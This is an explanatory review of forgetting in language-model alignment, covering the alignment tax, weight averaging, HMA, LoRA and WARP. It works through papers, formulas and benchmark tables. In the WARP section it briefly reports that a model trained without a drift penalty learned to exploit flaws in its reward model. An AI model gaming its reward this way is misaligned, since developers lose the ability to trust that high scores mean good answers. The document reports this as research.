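# Weight averaging and low-rank updates as ways to reduce forgetting in alignment fine-tuning

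## Forgetting in alignment fine-tuning and how it is measured

Pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, uses by far the most data and produces a model that continues text plausibly. Later stages, together called post-training, turn this model into an assistant that follows instructions and gives answers people like. Much of this work is called alignment, because it brings the model's behavior closer to what users and developers want. A model that alignment has made more helpful in conversation may translate worse than before, or fail reading-comprehension questions it used to answer correctly. Researchers call this forgetting, and how large it appears depends a good deal on how they measure it.

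### From pretraining to preference training

A language model computes how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given the text so far. It does this using billions of adjustable numbers called weights, most of which are in large matrices. During pretraining, an algorithm takes a stretch of text, compares the model's predictions with the tokens that follow, and shifts every weight slightly to make those tokens more probable. The learning rate sets how big the shifts are. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Olmo 3 7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, was trained this way on 6 trillion tokens, then on another 100 billion in a second phase.

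Fine-tuning continues training on far less data, chosen for a purpose. The update, written Δ, is the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before it. It has one number for every weight in the model and includes every change fine-tuning made, wanted or not.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the sequence of steps that later work used as a template. They started from GPT-3, OpenAI's pretrained model. The first step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which means training on example prompts and answers. Contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts for this step. SFT is also called instruction tuning when the examples teach a model to follow instructions in general. Next, labelers ranked alternative outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a second network, the reward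 model, to predict which answer a labeler would prefer. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the SFT model so that its answers scored higher with the reward model. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The name RLHF often also covers simpler methods of preference training, such as rejection sampling and direct preference optimization (DPO). *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses a form of rejection sampling that samples several answers to each prompt from the current model, keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, fine-tunes the model on the kept answers, and repeats the loop with the resulting model. DPO needs no separate reward model. It trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, adjusting the weights to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected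 one.

Current pipelines use several of these in sequence. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning as successive stages. For the conversational version, SFT used about 2.2 million examples and DPO about 260,000 pairs. The order varies between developers. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the released checkpoints of Apertus 1.5 as SFT, then reinforcement learning, then DPO, then a final alignment stage. One branch of Olmo 3 applies reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model, without SFT.

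### The alignment tax, and where to start counting

Forgetting here means the loss, after fine-tuning, of abilities the model showed before. The alignment tax is the forgetting caused by instruction tuning or preference training. Ouyang and colleagues used the term when their RLHF models scored below GPT-3 on several public benchmarks. *CapTrack* (2026) defines forgetting more broadly, including changes in a model's default behavior and in its compliance with required formats as well as losses of competence.

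"Before" is ambiguous when training has several stages, as the results of Ouyang and colleagues for their largest models (175 billion weights) show. In HellaSwag, the model must give the most sensible continuation of a short description. In DROP, it must answer questions about a paragraph that require counting or arithmetic. A few-shot prompt includes worked examples, while a zero-shot prompt has none.

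| Test | Pretrained (GPT-3) | After SFT | After RLHF (PPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, few-shot (accuracy, %) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 |
| DROP, zero-shot (F1 score) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 |
| DROP, few-shot (F1 score) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 |

Counted from the pretrained model, the RLHF model lost 3.2 points on HellaSwag. Counted from the SFT model, it gained 1.8. On zero-shot DROP the loss is more than 14 points by the first reckoning and under 3 by the second, so nearly all the damage seems to come from SFT. The few-shot row points the other way: SFT cost nothing and RLHF cost about 8 points. (The comparison is slightly loose, since PPO began from a variant of the SFT model that had some pretraining text mixed into its training.)

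Papers on remedies differ in which model they use as the baseline. Lin and colleagues use the SFT model, so their alignment tax covers only what is lost in preference training. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already put through instruction and preference training. Using the model that enters a stage as the baseline is right for measuring the loss from that stage, while measuring the total loss requires the pretrained model. The loss from one stage is a poor guide to the total, and a remedy can do well on one measure while leaving most of the loss on the other.

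### The trade-off curve

Forgetting also depends on how far training has gone. As Lin and colleagues trained a model with RLHF, its reward rose while its performance on translation and reading comprehension kept falling. Its performance on common-sense question answering improved at first, then fell too. Low forgetting alone doesn't show that a method works well, because a model that had learned nothing new would also show no forgetting.

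For this reason, researchers plot retained ability against new learning. A method's trade-off curve, or Pareto front, shows the highest retained ability it reaches at each level of new learning. In an invented example, a researcher runs two methods, A and B, at three strengths each on a model that starts with an ability score of 70.

| Method and setting | New learning (points gained) | Retained ability | Forgetting |
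|---|---|---|---|
| A, strong | 8 | 56 | 14 |
| A, medium | 6 | 63 | 7 |
| A, weak | 4 | 67 | 3 |
| B, strong | 8 | 63 | 7 |
| B, medium | 6 | 67 | 3 |
| B, weak | 4 | 69 | 1 |

Changing A from the strong to the medium setting halves its forgetting but also reduces new learning by 2 points. This moves the model along A's trade-off curve without improving the method. B has a better curve because it retains more than A at each level of new learning in the table.

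Now suppose someone compares A at its strong setting with B at medium, perhaps because those are the defaults. Retained ability rises from 56 to 67, but only 4 of those 11 points are due to B. Running A at medium would have gained the other 7 for the same 2-point loss of learning. If B had retained only 63 at medium, it would have had no advantage over training less with A. A fair test therefore runs each method at several strengths and compares retained ability at equal levels of learning. Even then there may be no overall winner, since the two curves can cross, and a method can also fail to reach the higher levels of learning.

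Real results are often harder to interpret. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the full set of helpfulness preferences raised its alignment score by 3.76 points and lowered its average on five ability benchmarks by 5.35. Training on a random subset raised alignment by 3.16 and lowered ability by 2.09, which is less than half the loss per point gained. But if the last gains in alignment bring the largest losses in ability, as in the invented table, a shorter run on the full data might have reached the same scores as the subset. These two results alone are not enough to tell whether the subset and the full data follow the same trade-off curve.

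Some papers combine acquisition and forgetting into a single score. *InstructReplay* (2026), which concerns teaching models new facts, subtracts forgetting from acquisition. Any such score weights old ability against new, and a different weighting can change which method scores best. *InstructReplay* reports that its findings stay the same as long as a point of forgetting counts for more than 0.31 of a point of acquisition.

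### What averages hide

The vertical axis of such a plot is usually an average over benchmarks, which can hide losses in two ways. First, a large loss on one benchmark can be masked by better results on others. Most of the random subset's average loss of 2.09 points comes from HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where the score fell by 7.3 points, compared with 3.7 points for the full data. HumanEval has just 164 problems, so the larger drop amounts to twelve problems, and luck may account for part of it. *InstructReplay* counts any improvement as zero when it averages the declines, so that gains cannot offset losses, and also reports the largest single decline.

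The second way is within a single benchmark. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly before and after training may have kept the same 60, or it may have lost 15 of them and gained 15 others. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that such gains and losses should not cancel out, since knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another. They compare answers question by question. Raw forgetting, F, is the share of questions that go from right to wrong, and backward transfer is the share that go from wrong to right. The change in accuracy shows only the difference between the two. When they applied the measure (with the correction below) to the instruction tuning of Qwen2.5-7B, they found 8.2% forgotten and 11.0% gained, which a plain average would show as a small improvement.

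On multiple-choice tests some flips are luck. A model may guess correctly before training and incorrectly after, with no change in what it knows. Harmon and colleagues estimate how many such flips to expect by assuming that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the k options. Write a for accuracy. All the wrong answers, a share 1 − a, are then failed guesses, and since a guess fails k − 1 times for every time it succeeds, lucky guesses make up (1 − a) / (k − 1) of the questions. A chance flip needs a lucky guess before training and a wrong answer after it:

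F_chance = (1 − a_before) / (k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

F_true = F − F_chance, or zero if that is negative

Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on a test with four options, and no question goes from wrong to right, so raw forgetting is 10%. Lucky guesses before training make up 0.20 / 3 = 0.067 of the answers. Multiplying this by the 0.30 wrong afterwards gives 0.02, and subtracting that from raw forgetting gives a corrected figure of 8%. The text of the paper and of its later conference version, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), gives about 6%, but the formula gives 8%. The same reasoning caps forgetting at what the model truly knew before training, which here is 0.80 − 0.067, or about 73% of the questions.

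The correction is probably too small if models do guess in this way. It multiplies the share of lucky guesses by the overall error rate after training, which is right only if guessed questions are no more likely than others to be answered wrong the next time. A model with 80% accuracy on four-option questions would be guessing on 26.7% of them. If training leaves it unchanged and it guesses afresh on each run, 5% of all questions will go from right to wrong by luck alone. The formula subtracts only 1.3%, leaving 3.7% as apparent forgetting. In practice the leftover noise looks smaller. Harmon and colleagues measured 1.3% forgetting after correction for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-weight model that its training seems to have barely changed. They also counted only the flips on which two separate runs agreed, and this stricter count correlated closely with the corrected measure. Differences of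 about a percentage point still deserve little weight.

Even a genuine flip may not mean that the weights have lost the knowledge. Harmon and colleagues found that models specialized for code appeared to forget a great deal when tested with a chat-style prompt, but much less when the prompt included worked examples. Some models had put the correct answer inside code, where the scoring program did not find it. The DROP scores above may reflect something similar, since the decline from SFT disappears when the prompt contains examples.

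Losses on some prompts can also build up during training while average accuracy rises or holds steady. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) compare each prompt's current success rate with its best at any earlier checkpoint. The net change is then the attained gain minus the unrecovered loss. In one run, they trained Qwen2.5-3B with supervised learning on math solutions, in the order a reinforcement-learning run had produced them. The model gained 15.6 points and lost 7.9, for a net improvement of 7.7. This measure is broader than forgetting as defined above because it includes abilities acquired during training, and taking the best of several noisy estimates inflates the loss. But *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a run where accuracy leveled off after about 100 steps while the number of problems the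 model had once solved but now failed kept rising.

### Two remedies and three views of them

Two of the proposed remedies directly limit the weight update. Weight averaging takes (1 − α) times the earlier weights plus α times the fine-tuned weights, which keeps only a fraction α of the update. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and restricts the update of each matrix to a product of two thin matrices.

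Lin and colleagues argue that weight averaging gives a better trade-off curve than nearly all other methods, including LoRA and early stopping. Others favor LoRA because they think an update confined to a few directions disturbs less of what the model learned in pretraining. Skeptics argue that full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, does as well as either method when the learning rate is small enough. If the skeptics are right, averaging and LoRA mostly move a model along a curve that full fine-tuning already offers. Researchers also disagree about which models benefit most, particularly whether it is small models or those pretrained on an unusually large amount of text for their size.

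## The case for averaging the models before and after alignment

Weight averaging happens after training, and the averaged model is the same size as either of the two original models and needs the same compute to run. Researchers used the method on image classifiers before they tried it on aligned language models.

### Averaging image models

In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021), Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues worked mainly with CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and captions from the web. CLIP can sort images into categories without further training by matching each image to the most similar caption. Used this way, it scores 76.2% on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, and averages 73.3% on five variants of ImageNet that include sketches and sculptures. Fine-tuning CLIP's final layer on ImageNet raises the ImageNet score to 85.4% but lowers the average on the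 variants to 71.8%.

Wortsman and colleagues averaged the weights from before and after fine-tuning, a method they named WiSE-FT. After they fine-tuned every layer, averaging raised accuracy on the five ImageNet variants by 4 to 6 percentage points over earlier methods, and on ImageNet itself by 1.6 points. On six further tests with unfamiliar images, an even mix scored 1.7 to 23.2 points higher than the fine-tuned model, and it lost at most 0.3 points on the images that fine-tuning had targeted. They recommended this even mix (α = 0.5) to users with no better information. Wortsman and other colleagues later averaged several fine-tuned versions of one model and called the result a model soup.

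It is not obvious that averaging should work. If fine-tuning changes only the final layer, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' outputs. But if it changes every layer, the output is not a linear function of the changed weights, so the two are no longer the same. Averaging two unrelated networks usually gives a model no better than one with random weights, partly because the networks may perform the same function in different places, so the average mixes unrelated parts.

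Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned the same model twice and found that error stayed low all along the straight line between the two sets of weights, a property known as linear mode connectivity. Wortsman and colleagues saw something similar between the original CLIP and its fine-tuned version, though they left the full explanation open. Starting from the same model does not guarantee this result, however. In *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023), which fine-tunes CLIP on partly masked images, a middle value of α was no longer close to the best. The suggested reason is that this training may move the weights out of the low-loss region, or basin, that the original model and most ordinary fine-tuned versions share.

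### Why part of an update can be worth more than its share

A simple calculation shows why a partial update can be a good bargain. Write θ₀ for the earlier weights, so that the averaged model has the weights θ₀ + αΔ. For a small enough change, the loss on the old tasks is approximately

L_old(θ₀ + αΔ) ≈ L_old(θ₀) + α (slope along Δ) + ½ α² (curvature along Δ)

If the earlier model is at a minimum of this loss, the slope there is zero and the middle term disappears. Forgetting is then sα², where s is the forgetting from the full update. s is larger when the update is longer or when the old abilities are more sensitive to changes in the update's direction.

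Now assume that the fine-tuned model sits at a minimum of the new loss. The averaged model still has a distance of (1 − α)Δ to go, so it falls short of the full gain, g, by g(1 − α)². What it has gained is

g − g(1 − α)² = g(2α − α²)

| Mixing share α | Gain kept | Forgetting incurred |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 36% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 64% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% |

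Applying half of the update gives 75% of the gain and 25% of the forgetting. The first steps away from the earlier model cause almost no forgetting because the old loss is flat there, and the last steps toward the fine-tuned model add almost no gain because the new loss is flat there.

The calculation also explains how an averaged model can outperform both of the models it combines. On a test that draws equally on old and new abilities, the net result is g(2α − α²) − sα², which is highest at α = g/(g + s). This value always lies between the two models, and it is 0.5 when the full update would gain as much as it loses. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2026) reports that some averages of the models before and after alignment were more accurate than either model. These averages also recovered much of the calibration lost in alignment, so their confidence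 more closely matched how often they were right.

Forgetting and gain depend only on where the weights end up, so any method that halves the same update, not just averaging, keeps 75% of the gain and causes 25% of the forgetting. If training moved the weights in a straight line, a shorter run or a lower learning rate would work as well as averaging.

Real training rarely does that, and other methods end up off the line. In an invented example, an update moves the weights equally far in two directions, and the new loss is four times as sharply curved in the first as in the second. An L2 penalty, which penalizes distance from the earlier weights, reduces the movement more in the second direction, where there is less to gain. If the old abilities are equally sensitive to movement in both directions, the penalty achieves 75% of the gain with about 20% of the forgetting, which is better than averaging.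 If they are also four times as sensitive in the first direction, the penalty causes 28% of the forgetting for the same gain, and averaging is better. Early stopping gives similar figures, about 20% and 30%. Averaging is the best possible method when the curvature of the old loss is proportional to that of the new loss in every direction. Otherwise, another method can do better. Experiments are needed to determine which case holds for language models.

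The assumptions can also fail. If fine-tuning stops well before the new loss reaches its minimum, half of the update brings little more than half of the gain. If the earlier model is not at a minimum for some ability, the slope term remains, and a small update may improve that ability before a larger one harms it. This would fit Lin and colleagues' finding that scores on common-sense questions rose early in RLHF and then fell.

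### The comparison with other remedies

Lin and colleagues ran the main test of whether averaging reduces the alignment tax. They chose OpenLLaMA-3B, a model with 3 billion weights, because its pretraining data is public and they wanted to try mixing some of it back into training. They first fine-tuned the model on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, then ran ten rounds of rejection sampling on prompts from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. Each round used 2,048 prompts, with 32 answers to each.

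They measured retained ability with three groups of tests. The common sense tests were the multiple-choice sets ARC, RACE and PIQA. The reading comprehension tests were SQuAD and DROP, and the translation test used French-to-English sentences from the WMT 2014 competition. For each group, they plotted ability against reward and traced a curve for each remedy by varying its strength.

| Remedy | How it limits forgetting | Settings |
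|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Ends RLHF before the last round | 2, 4, 6 or 8 of the 10 rounds |
| L1 penalty | Charges for the total size of the weight changes | Five strengths, 0.04 to 1 |
| L2 penalty | Charges for the distance from the earlier weights | Five strengths, 0.01 to 0.1 |
| LoRA | Confines the update to a low rank | Ranks from 16 to 512 |
| Distillation | Charges for outputs that differ from the earlier model's | Three strengths, 0.00001 to 0.1 |
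| Replay | Mixes pretraining text into RLHF | 0.25 to 4 times the alignment data |
| KL penalty (with PPO) | Lowers the reward as output probabilities drift | 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 |

All the remedies that work without pretraining data reduced forgetting, but they also lowered reward somewhat. Averaging gave a better trade-off between the two than nearly all of the others. In separate runs with PPO, it also did much better than the KL penalty, the standard safeguard in that kind of training.

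Replay came closest. It did better than averaging on reading comprehension and worse on common sense and translation, although it was the only remedy with access to pretraining text. Lin and colleagues suggest that the sample was too small to cover every ability. At the highest setting it would have been 1.6 billion tokens out of 1.2 trillion, or 0.13%. (The paper gives 0.03%, which is the figure for the 400 million tokens of alignment data.)

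This is good evidence that averaging is at least competitive, but the comparison was not quite even. Averaging needs no retraining, so trying another value of α takes only an evaluation, whereas distillation was tested at three settings and early stopping at four. A method tested at more settings has more chances to reach one of the best trade-offs between reward and forgetting. The training also differed. For remedies that change the training, the team first ran ordinary rejection sampling until the reward leveled off, collected the best answers along the way, and then fine-tuned the starting model on this fixed collection with the remedy applied. The averaged model came from the ordinary run, in which the model learned from its own answers in each round.

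The training setup may have put LoRA at a disadvantage. When Lin and colleagues applied it only to the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, only the highest rank, 512, reached a reasonable reward. When they also applied it to the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, rank 16 was enough. They used a learning rate of 0.00001 for both LoRA and full fine-tuning, except in their PPO experiments, where they gave LoRA ten times the rate of full fine-tuning. They noted that LoRA might reach a higher reward in those experiments because full fine-tuning tended to collapse.

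The learning rate also matters for the main result. Lin and colleagues tried 0.000001, 0.000002 and 0.00001 for rejection sampling and used the highest. They did not list a lower rate among the remedies for forgetting, so their comparison does not rule out the skeptics' view that a lower rate would work as well as averaging.

### The feature-diversity argument

If averaging beats other ways of limiting an update, the calculation above fully explains why only if the two losses happen to curve in a suitable way. Lin and colleagues offer another explanation, in which averaging gives a model more independent evidence. In the simplified theory of classification they adapt, each input has many features, such as a dog's shape and the texture of its coat, and each feature indicates a class. With probability p, a feature fails and indicates a class at random.

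Two models, trained on two tasks, each use n features and have n_o of them in common. The effect of averaging, ξ, is the change in accuracy when the averaged model replaces each task's own model, averaged over the two tasks. The proposition compares two tasks with the same classes and two tasks with no class in common:

ξ_same − ξ_different = F_p(√2 (1 − p) n / √(n + n_o)) − F_p((1 − p)√n)

The function F_p converts the strength of the vote into accuracy and increases with its argument. For tasks with the same classes, the first term is the accuracy of the averaged model and the second is the accuracy of a single model. Averaging has no effect when the tasks have different classes, because one model's features carry no information about the other's classes.

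With n = 20 and p = 0.2, a single model has a vote strength of 0.8 × √20 = 3.58. Averaging two models raises this to 5.06 if they share no features, but leaves it at 3.58 if they share all 20, because the second model adds no new features. The extra strength barely improves accuracy here, since a vote among 20 features this reliable is almost always correct. The benefit is clearer with weaker features. With p = 0.8 and two classes, the formula gives an accuracy of 82% for a single model and 90% for the average of two models that share no features.

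The proof needs strong assumptions. The features must fail independently and point in unrelated directions, and the noise must be small. The classifier must be a single linear layer, and the two models must use the same number of features and be averaged with equal weight. Language models meet none of these conditions precisely, and writing helpful answers is not a classification task. A more specific problem is that the RLHF model was fine-tuned from the SFT model, so the two probably share most of their features, and the proposition guarantees the least benefit from averaging in that case.

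The formula also seems to describe averaging the two models' outputs, which is not how the paper defines averaging. When outputs are averaged, a feature that both models use gets two votes and any other feature gets one, which gives the formula above. The paper instead averages the part that selects features and, separately, the part that classifies them. The model then multiplies the two averaged parts, so a shared feature counts double in each and gets four votes. With this count, the same steps give a vote strength of √2 (1 − p)(n + n_o) / √(n + 7n_o).

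| Features in common (of 20) | Single model | Average, by the paper's formula | Average, with four votes for shared features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.58 | 5.06 | 5.06 |
| 5 | 3.58 | 4.53 | 3.81 |
| 10 | 3.58 | 4.13 | 3.58 |
| 15 | 3.58 | 3.82 | 3.54 |
| 20 | 3.58 | 3.58 | 3.58 |

The original and corrected counts agree when the models share none or all of their features. In between, under the corrected count, averaging helps only when the models share fewer than half of their features, and slightly hurts when they share more. The general idea may still be right, but the proposition gives little reason to expect a benefit from averaging models as closely related as those before and after alignment.

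### Averaging one block of layers at a time

Lin and colleagues used the theory to make a directly testable prediction that averaging should help most in the lower layers of a language model, those nearest the input. This is because these layers represent words in ways that almost any task can use, so translation and helpful conversation use them in similar ways.

To test this, Lin and colleagues divided the model's 26 layers into an input block (layers 1 to 8), a middle block (9 to 17) and an output block (18 to 26). They averaged one block at a time with its pre-RLHF version and left the other two unchanged. The three blocks gave clearly different trade-off curves. Averaging the input block improved performance on the language tasks and also raised the reward. They found the same with DPO and PPO.

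Undoing part of the update raised the reward, contrary to the calculation above, in which the fine-tuned model is at a minimum of the new loss and undoing any of the update can only reduce the gain. Better features in the lower layers would explain the rise, as the theory says. But rejection sampling trains the model to imitate high-scoring answers rather than to maximize the reward directly, so the lower layers may have moved further than was useful. In that case, a lower learning rate or a penalty on those layers might have had the same effect. The experiment supports treating layers differently, but it doesn't show that averaging is the only way to benefit.

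### Separate shares for separate layers

Lin and colleagues turned this finding into a method, heterogeneous model averaging (HMA), which they called adaptive model averaging in an early version of the paper. HMA gives each block its own mixing share. The user sets the mean share, and the algorithm looks for the three shares with that mean that give the highest reward.

Searching for the three shares with full RLHF would take a lot of compute, so Lin and colleagues instead have the RLHF model answer prompts from its training set. They take about 2,000 answers from the 5,000 with the highest rewards and adjust the shares to make those answers as probable as possible. The search needs no data from the abilities it is meant to protect. Because it adjusts only three numbers, it also has little room to raise the reward by making the model worse at everything else.

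HMA improved on the curve of plain averaging for rejection sampling, DPO and PPO. With six or nine blocks, it still beat plain averaging but did slightly worse than with three, with higher reward and lower reading comprehension. Lin and colleagues attributed this to overfitting. They also tried AdaMerging, an existing method that fits a separate share for every layer using data from a chosen task. When they fitted it to reading comprehension, it did poorly on common sense.

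They then applied HMA to two public models with about 7 billion weights each. Zephyr-7B-β is a version of Mistral-7B trained with SFT and then DPO, and Zephyr-7B-Gemma is built on Google's Gemma-7B. They measured the win rate by having GPT-4 compare each model's answers to AlpacaEval 2.0 prompts with GPT-4's own answers.

| Model | Win rate | Reading (F1 score) | Common sense (accuracy, %) | Translation (BLEU score) |
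|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10% | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| Zephyr-7B-β with HMA | 9.32% | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma with HMA | 11.5% | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

All eight scores rose, so HMA seems to have had no downside on these models. The gains are small, though. The first win rate rose by 1.22 points, which is about ten of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. The gains in common sense are too small to mean much, while those in reading comprehension are more convincing because they appear in both models. The table omits the models from before DPO, so readers cannot tell what share of the alignment tax HMA recovered. It also omits plain averaging, but Lin and colleagues compared that with HMA on Zephyr-7B-β using PairRM, a smaller preference model, and HMA did better there too.

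### Which model gets the share of 0.2?

Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2 for both plain averaging and HMA, and they used this value for the results in the table. They say it reduces the alignment tax without hurting alignment. In every formula in the paper, α is the RLHF model's share of the average. This matches the appendix, where averaging starts at the instruction-tuned model and ends at the RLHF model. A user who follows the paper would therefore keep only 20% of the RLHF update.

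The results are hard to reconcile with a share of 0.2 for the RLHF model. With that share, the simple calculation keeps only 36% of the gain, but Zephyr-7B-β had a higher win rate after HMA than before. If 0.2 were the earlier model's share, the RLHF model's share would be 0.8, and the calculation would give 96% of the gain and 64% of the forgetting. That is much closer to less forgetting with no visible loss of the gain.

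Before designing HMA, Lin and colleagues tested a few combinations by hand, such as 0.3 for the input block and 0.2 for the other two, and found that some of them beat using the same ratio for all three blocks. Their experiment with single blocks had shown that moving the input block back toward the earlier model was especially useful. The hand-picked combinations fit that result if α is the share of the earlier model. If α is instead the share of the RLHF model, they do the opposite, because the input block keeps more of RLHF than the other blocks do.

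The appendix also contradicts the description of HMA, which is supposed to keep the mean of the three shares at α. The formula there makes their sum equal to α, so the mean is only a third of α. The appendix's range for each share, 0.2α to 0.5α, agrees with the sum. If the experiments followed this formula, plain averaging and HMA with the same stated α mixed the models in different proportions. Under the literal reading of α, the HMA version of Zephyr-7B-β would have kept less than 7% of its DPO update on average and still won more comparisons than the full model. Under the reverse reading, it would have kept about 93%. The formula would also explain the results with more blocks, because spreading a fixed sum over nine blocks moves each block less toward the earlier model. That would raise reward and lower reading comprehension, as Lin and colleagues found, without any overfitting.

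0.2 is more likely to be the share of the earlier model, which makes the mixing share 0.8. This contradicts the formulas, so anyone who wants to use the recommendation should test both values. The curves are less affected, because reversing α relabels the points on a plain averaging curve without moving them. Plain averaging and HMA can also still be compared by ability at equal reward, but not at equal α.

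### Whether averaging costs any alignment

Other work suggests that averaging usually lowers reward. *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (2024) reports that interpolating between SFT and RLHF models reduced the alignment tax but also reduced the alignment reward. The simple calculation predicts this loss of reward for any share below 1. The loss motivated a new method that merges the models at every training step, which was tested on Qwen and LLaMA models with 1.8 to 8 billion weights.

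The trade-off can be hard to see when success depends on old abilities as well as new ones. When Hu and colleagues' averaged models beat both originals, they did so on accuracy, which alignment is not mainly meant to improve. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) gives a similar example from supervised training on reasoning problems. Late in this training, a model answers more problems correctly on the first attempt, but its attempts become more alike, so extra attempts help less. Averaging the weights of an early and a late checkpoint combined the variety of the first with the accuracy of the second. The averaged model was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning than either checkpoint, reaching higher first-attempt accuracy with less data.

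Benchmark scores can also miss damage that a reader would notice. *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge* covers sixteen models with 7 to 70 billion weights and three merging methods. The simplest method, task arithmetic, can be the same as plain weight averaging when there is only one fine-tuned model. Merging sometimes made the text worse even when overall performance appeared to improve. A trade-off curve that plots only reward and test scores would not show this.

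## Merging several models and averaging during training

Plain averaging of two finished models can only reach points on the straight line between their weights. To reach other points, researchers have trained several models and merged them, or averaged weights during training. Some of these methods perform better than a single average, but they often use more compute or have more settings to tune, which makes it harder to tell where the gain comes from.

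### WARP: a moving anchor and two merges

Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, combined three kinds of averaging in one RLHF method. They started from a supervised fine-tuned version of Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, and trained it with reinforcement learning on conversation prompts. Training of this kind usually maximizes

r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_anchor(y))

Here r(y) is the reward model's score for an answer y, π(y) is the probability of that answer under the model in training, and π_anchor(y) is its probability under a reference model, the anchor. Averaged over the model's own answers, the log term is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's outputs have drifted from the anchor's. β sets how strongly drift is penalized. The anchor is normally the SFT model and stays fixed throughout training. With a fixed anchor, a higher β reduces drift but also holds the reward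 down.

WARP's first change is to make the anchor a moving average of the model's own weights θ. After each training step,

θ_anchor ← (1 − μ) θ_anchor + μ θ

With μ = 0.01, the anchor moves 1% of the way toward the current weights each step, so it trails them by about 100 steps. Runs lasted 9,000 steps, so the SFT weights' contribution to the anchor becomes negligible long before the end. The penalty therefore slows the model's drift without setting a fixed limit on it.

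With the SFT model as a fixed anchor, the reward rose no higher than about −0.62 when β was 0.1 and about −0.46 when it was 0.01. Without a penalty, the KL from the SFT model reached 200 within about 1,000 steps, largely because the model had learned to exploit flaws in the reward model. The moving anchor gave a higher reward at a given KL than any of these, except that the fixed anchor with β = 0.01 matched it while KL was low. *Model Soup for Better RLHF* similarly argues that a fixed anchor keeps training from finding better solutions further away.

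The second step merges models from separate runs. Ramé and colleagues trained two models from the same starting weights θ₀, changing only the order of the prompts. Write Δ₁ and Δ₂ for the two updates and Ω for the angle between them. Spherical interpolation, or SLERP, combines them as

θ_merged = θ₀ + [sin((1 − λ)Ω) / sin Ω] Δ₁ + [sin(λΩ) / sin Ω] Δ₂

where λ is the second model's share. The angle turned out to be close to 90° in every layer, so the two runs had moved in almost unrelated directions. With equal shares, each update then gets a factor of sin 45° / sin 90° = 0.71, whereas plain averaging would give it 0.5. The merged update is as long as each of the originals, while the plain average's update is only 71% as long. At equal shares, in other words, SLERP is plain averaging with the result stretched by 41%.

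The merged model earned a higher reward than either of its two source models, at a slightly higher KL. One likely reason is that each update has a part shared by both runs and a part specific to one. With factors of 0.71, the shared parts add up to 1.41 times their original size, while the run-specific parts point in unrelated directions, so their combined length does not grow. The shared part must be small, because the updates are nearly perpendicular, but it is also the part least likely to depend on the order of the prompts. Merging up to five runs improved the curve further, as we would expect if this explanation is right.

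The third step averages the merged model with the starting weights θ₀, giving the merged model a share α. Across six values of α between 0 and 1, the averaged models had more reward at the same KL than either run had during training. Reward rose fastest at small α, as the simple calculation predicts, but KL rose almost in proportion to α. At α = 0.3, the simple calculation gives 9% of the total KL, while a proportional rise gives 30%. If KL stands for forgetting, the first part of the update still gained more reward per unit of forgetting than the rest, but the advantage was smaller than predicted.

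WARP then starts another round from the averaged model with α = 0.3. This round has two new runs, another merge and another average. Results improved over several rounds, but by less each time.

### Where WARP's gain comes from

Ramé and colleagues found a much smaller gain in reward when they skipped the second run and averaged a single model back toward its starting weights. Averaging four checkpoints from one run before this step did not help. Most of the benefit in these experiments seems to come from using separate runs, which suggests that the simpler method of averaging one aligned model with its predecessor would gain less.

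Merging separate runs also requires more training. Three rounds of WARP take 46,000 steps, about five times the 9,000 of a single run. Longer training alone improved the results, so the comparison does not show that merging uses compute better than training for longer.

The team also compared answers side by side with those of models from Mistral. A slightly better answer scores 0.5, a better one 1 and a much better one 1.5, while a tie scores 0.

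| Model | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B 1.1, Google's own release | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| One run with the moving anchor | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, first round | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, third round | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, fifth round | 0.24 | 0.17 |

With the moving anchor alone, the model only matched the public release. Merging added 0.06 or 0.07 in the first round, and progress stopped after the third. Some of the gain in reward may come from longer answers, which reward models tend to score higher. At the same KL, the third round's answers were longer than the first's. Merging a normally trained model with one trained under a length penalty reduced this problem and also improved the curve.

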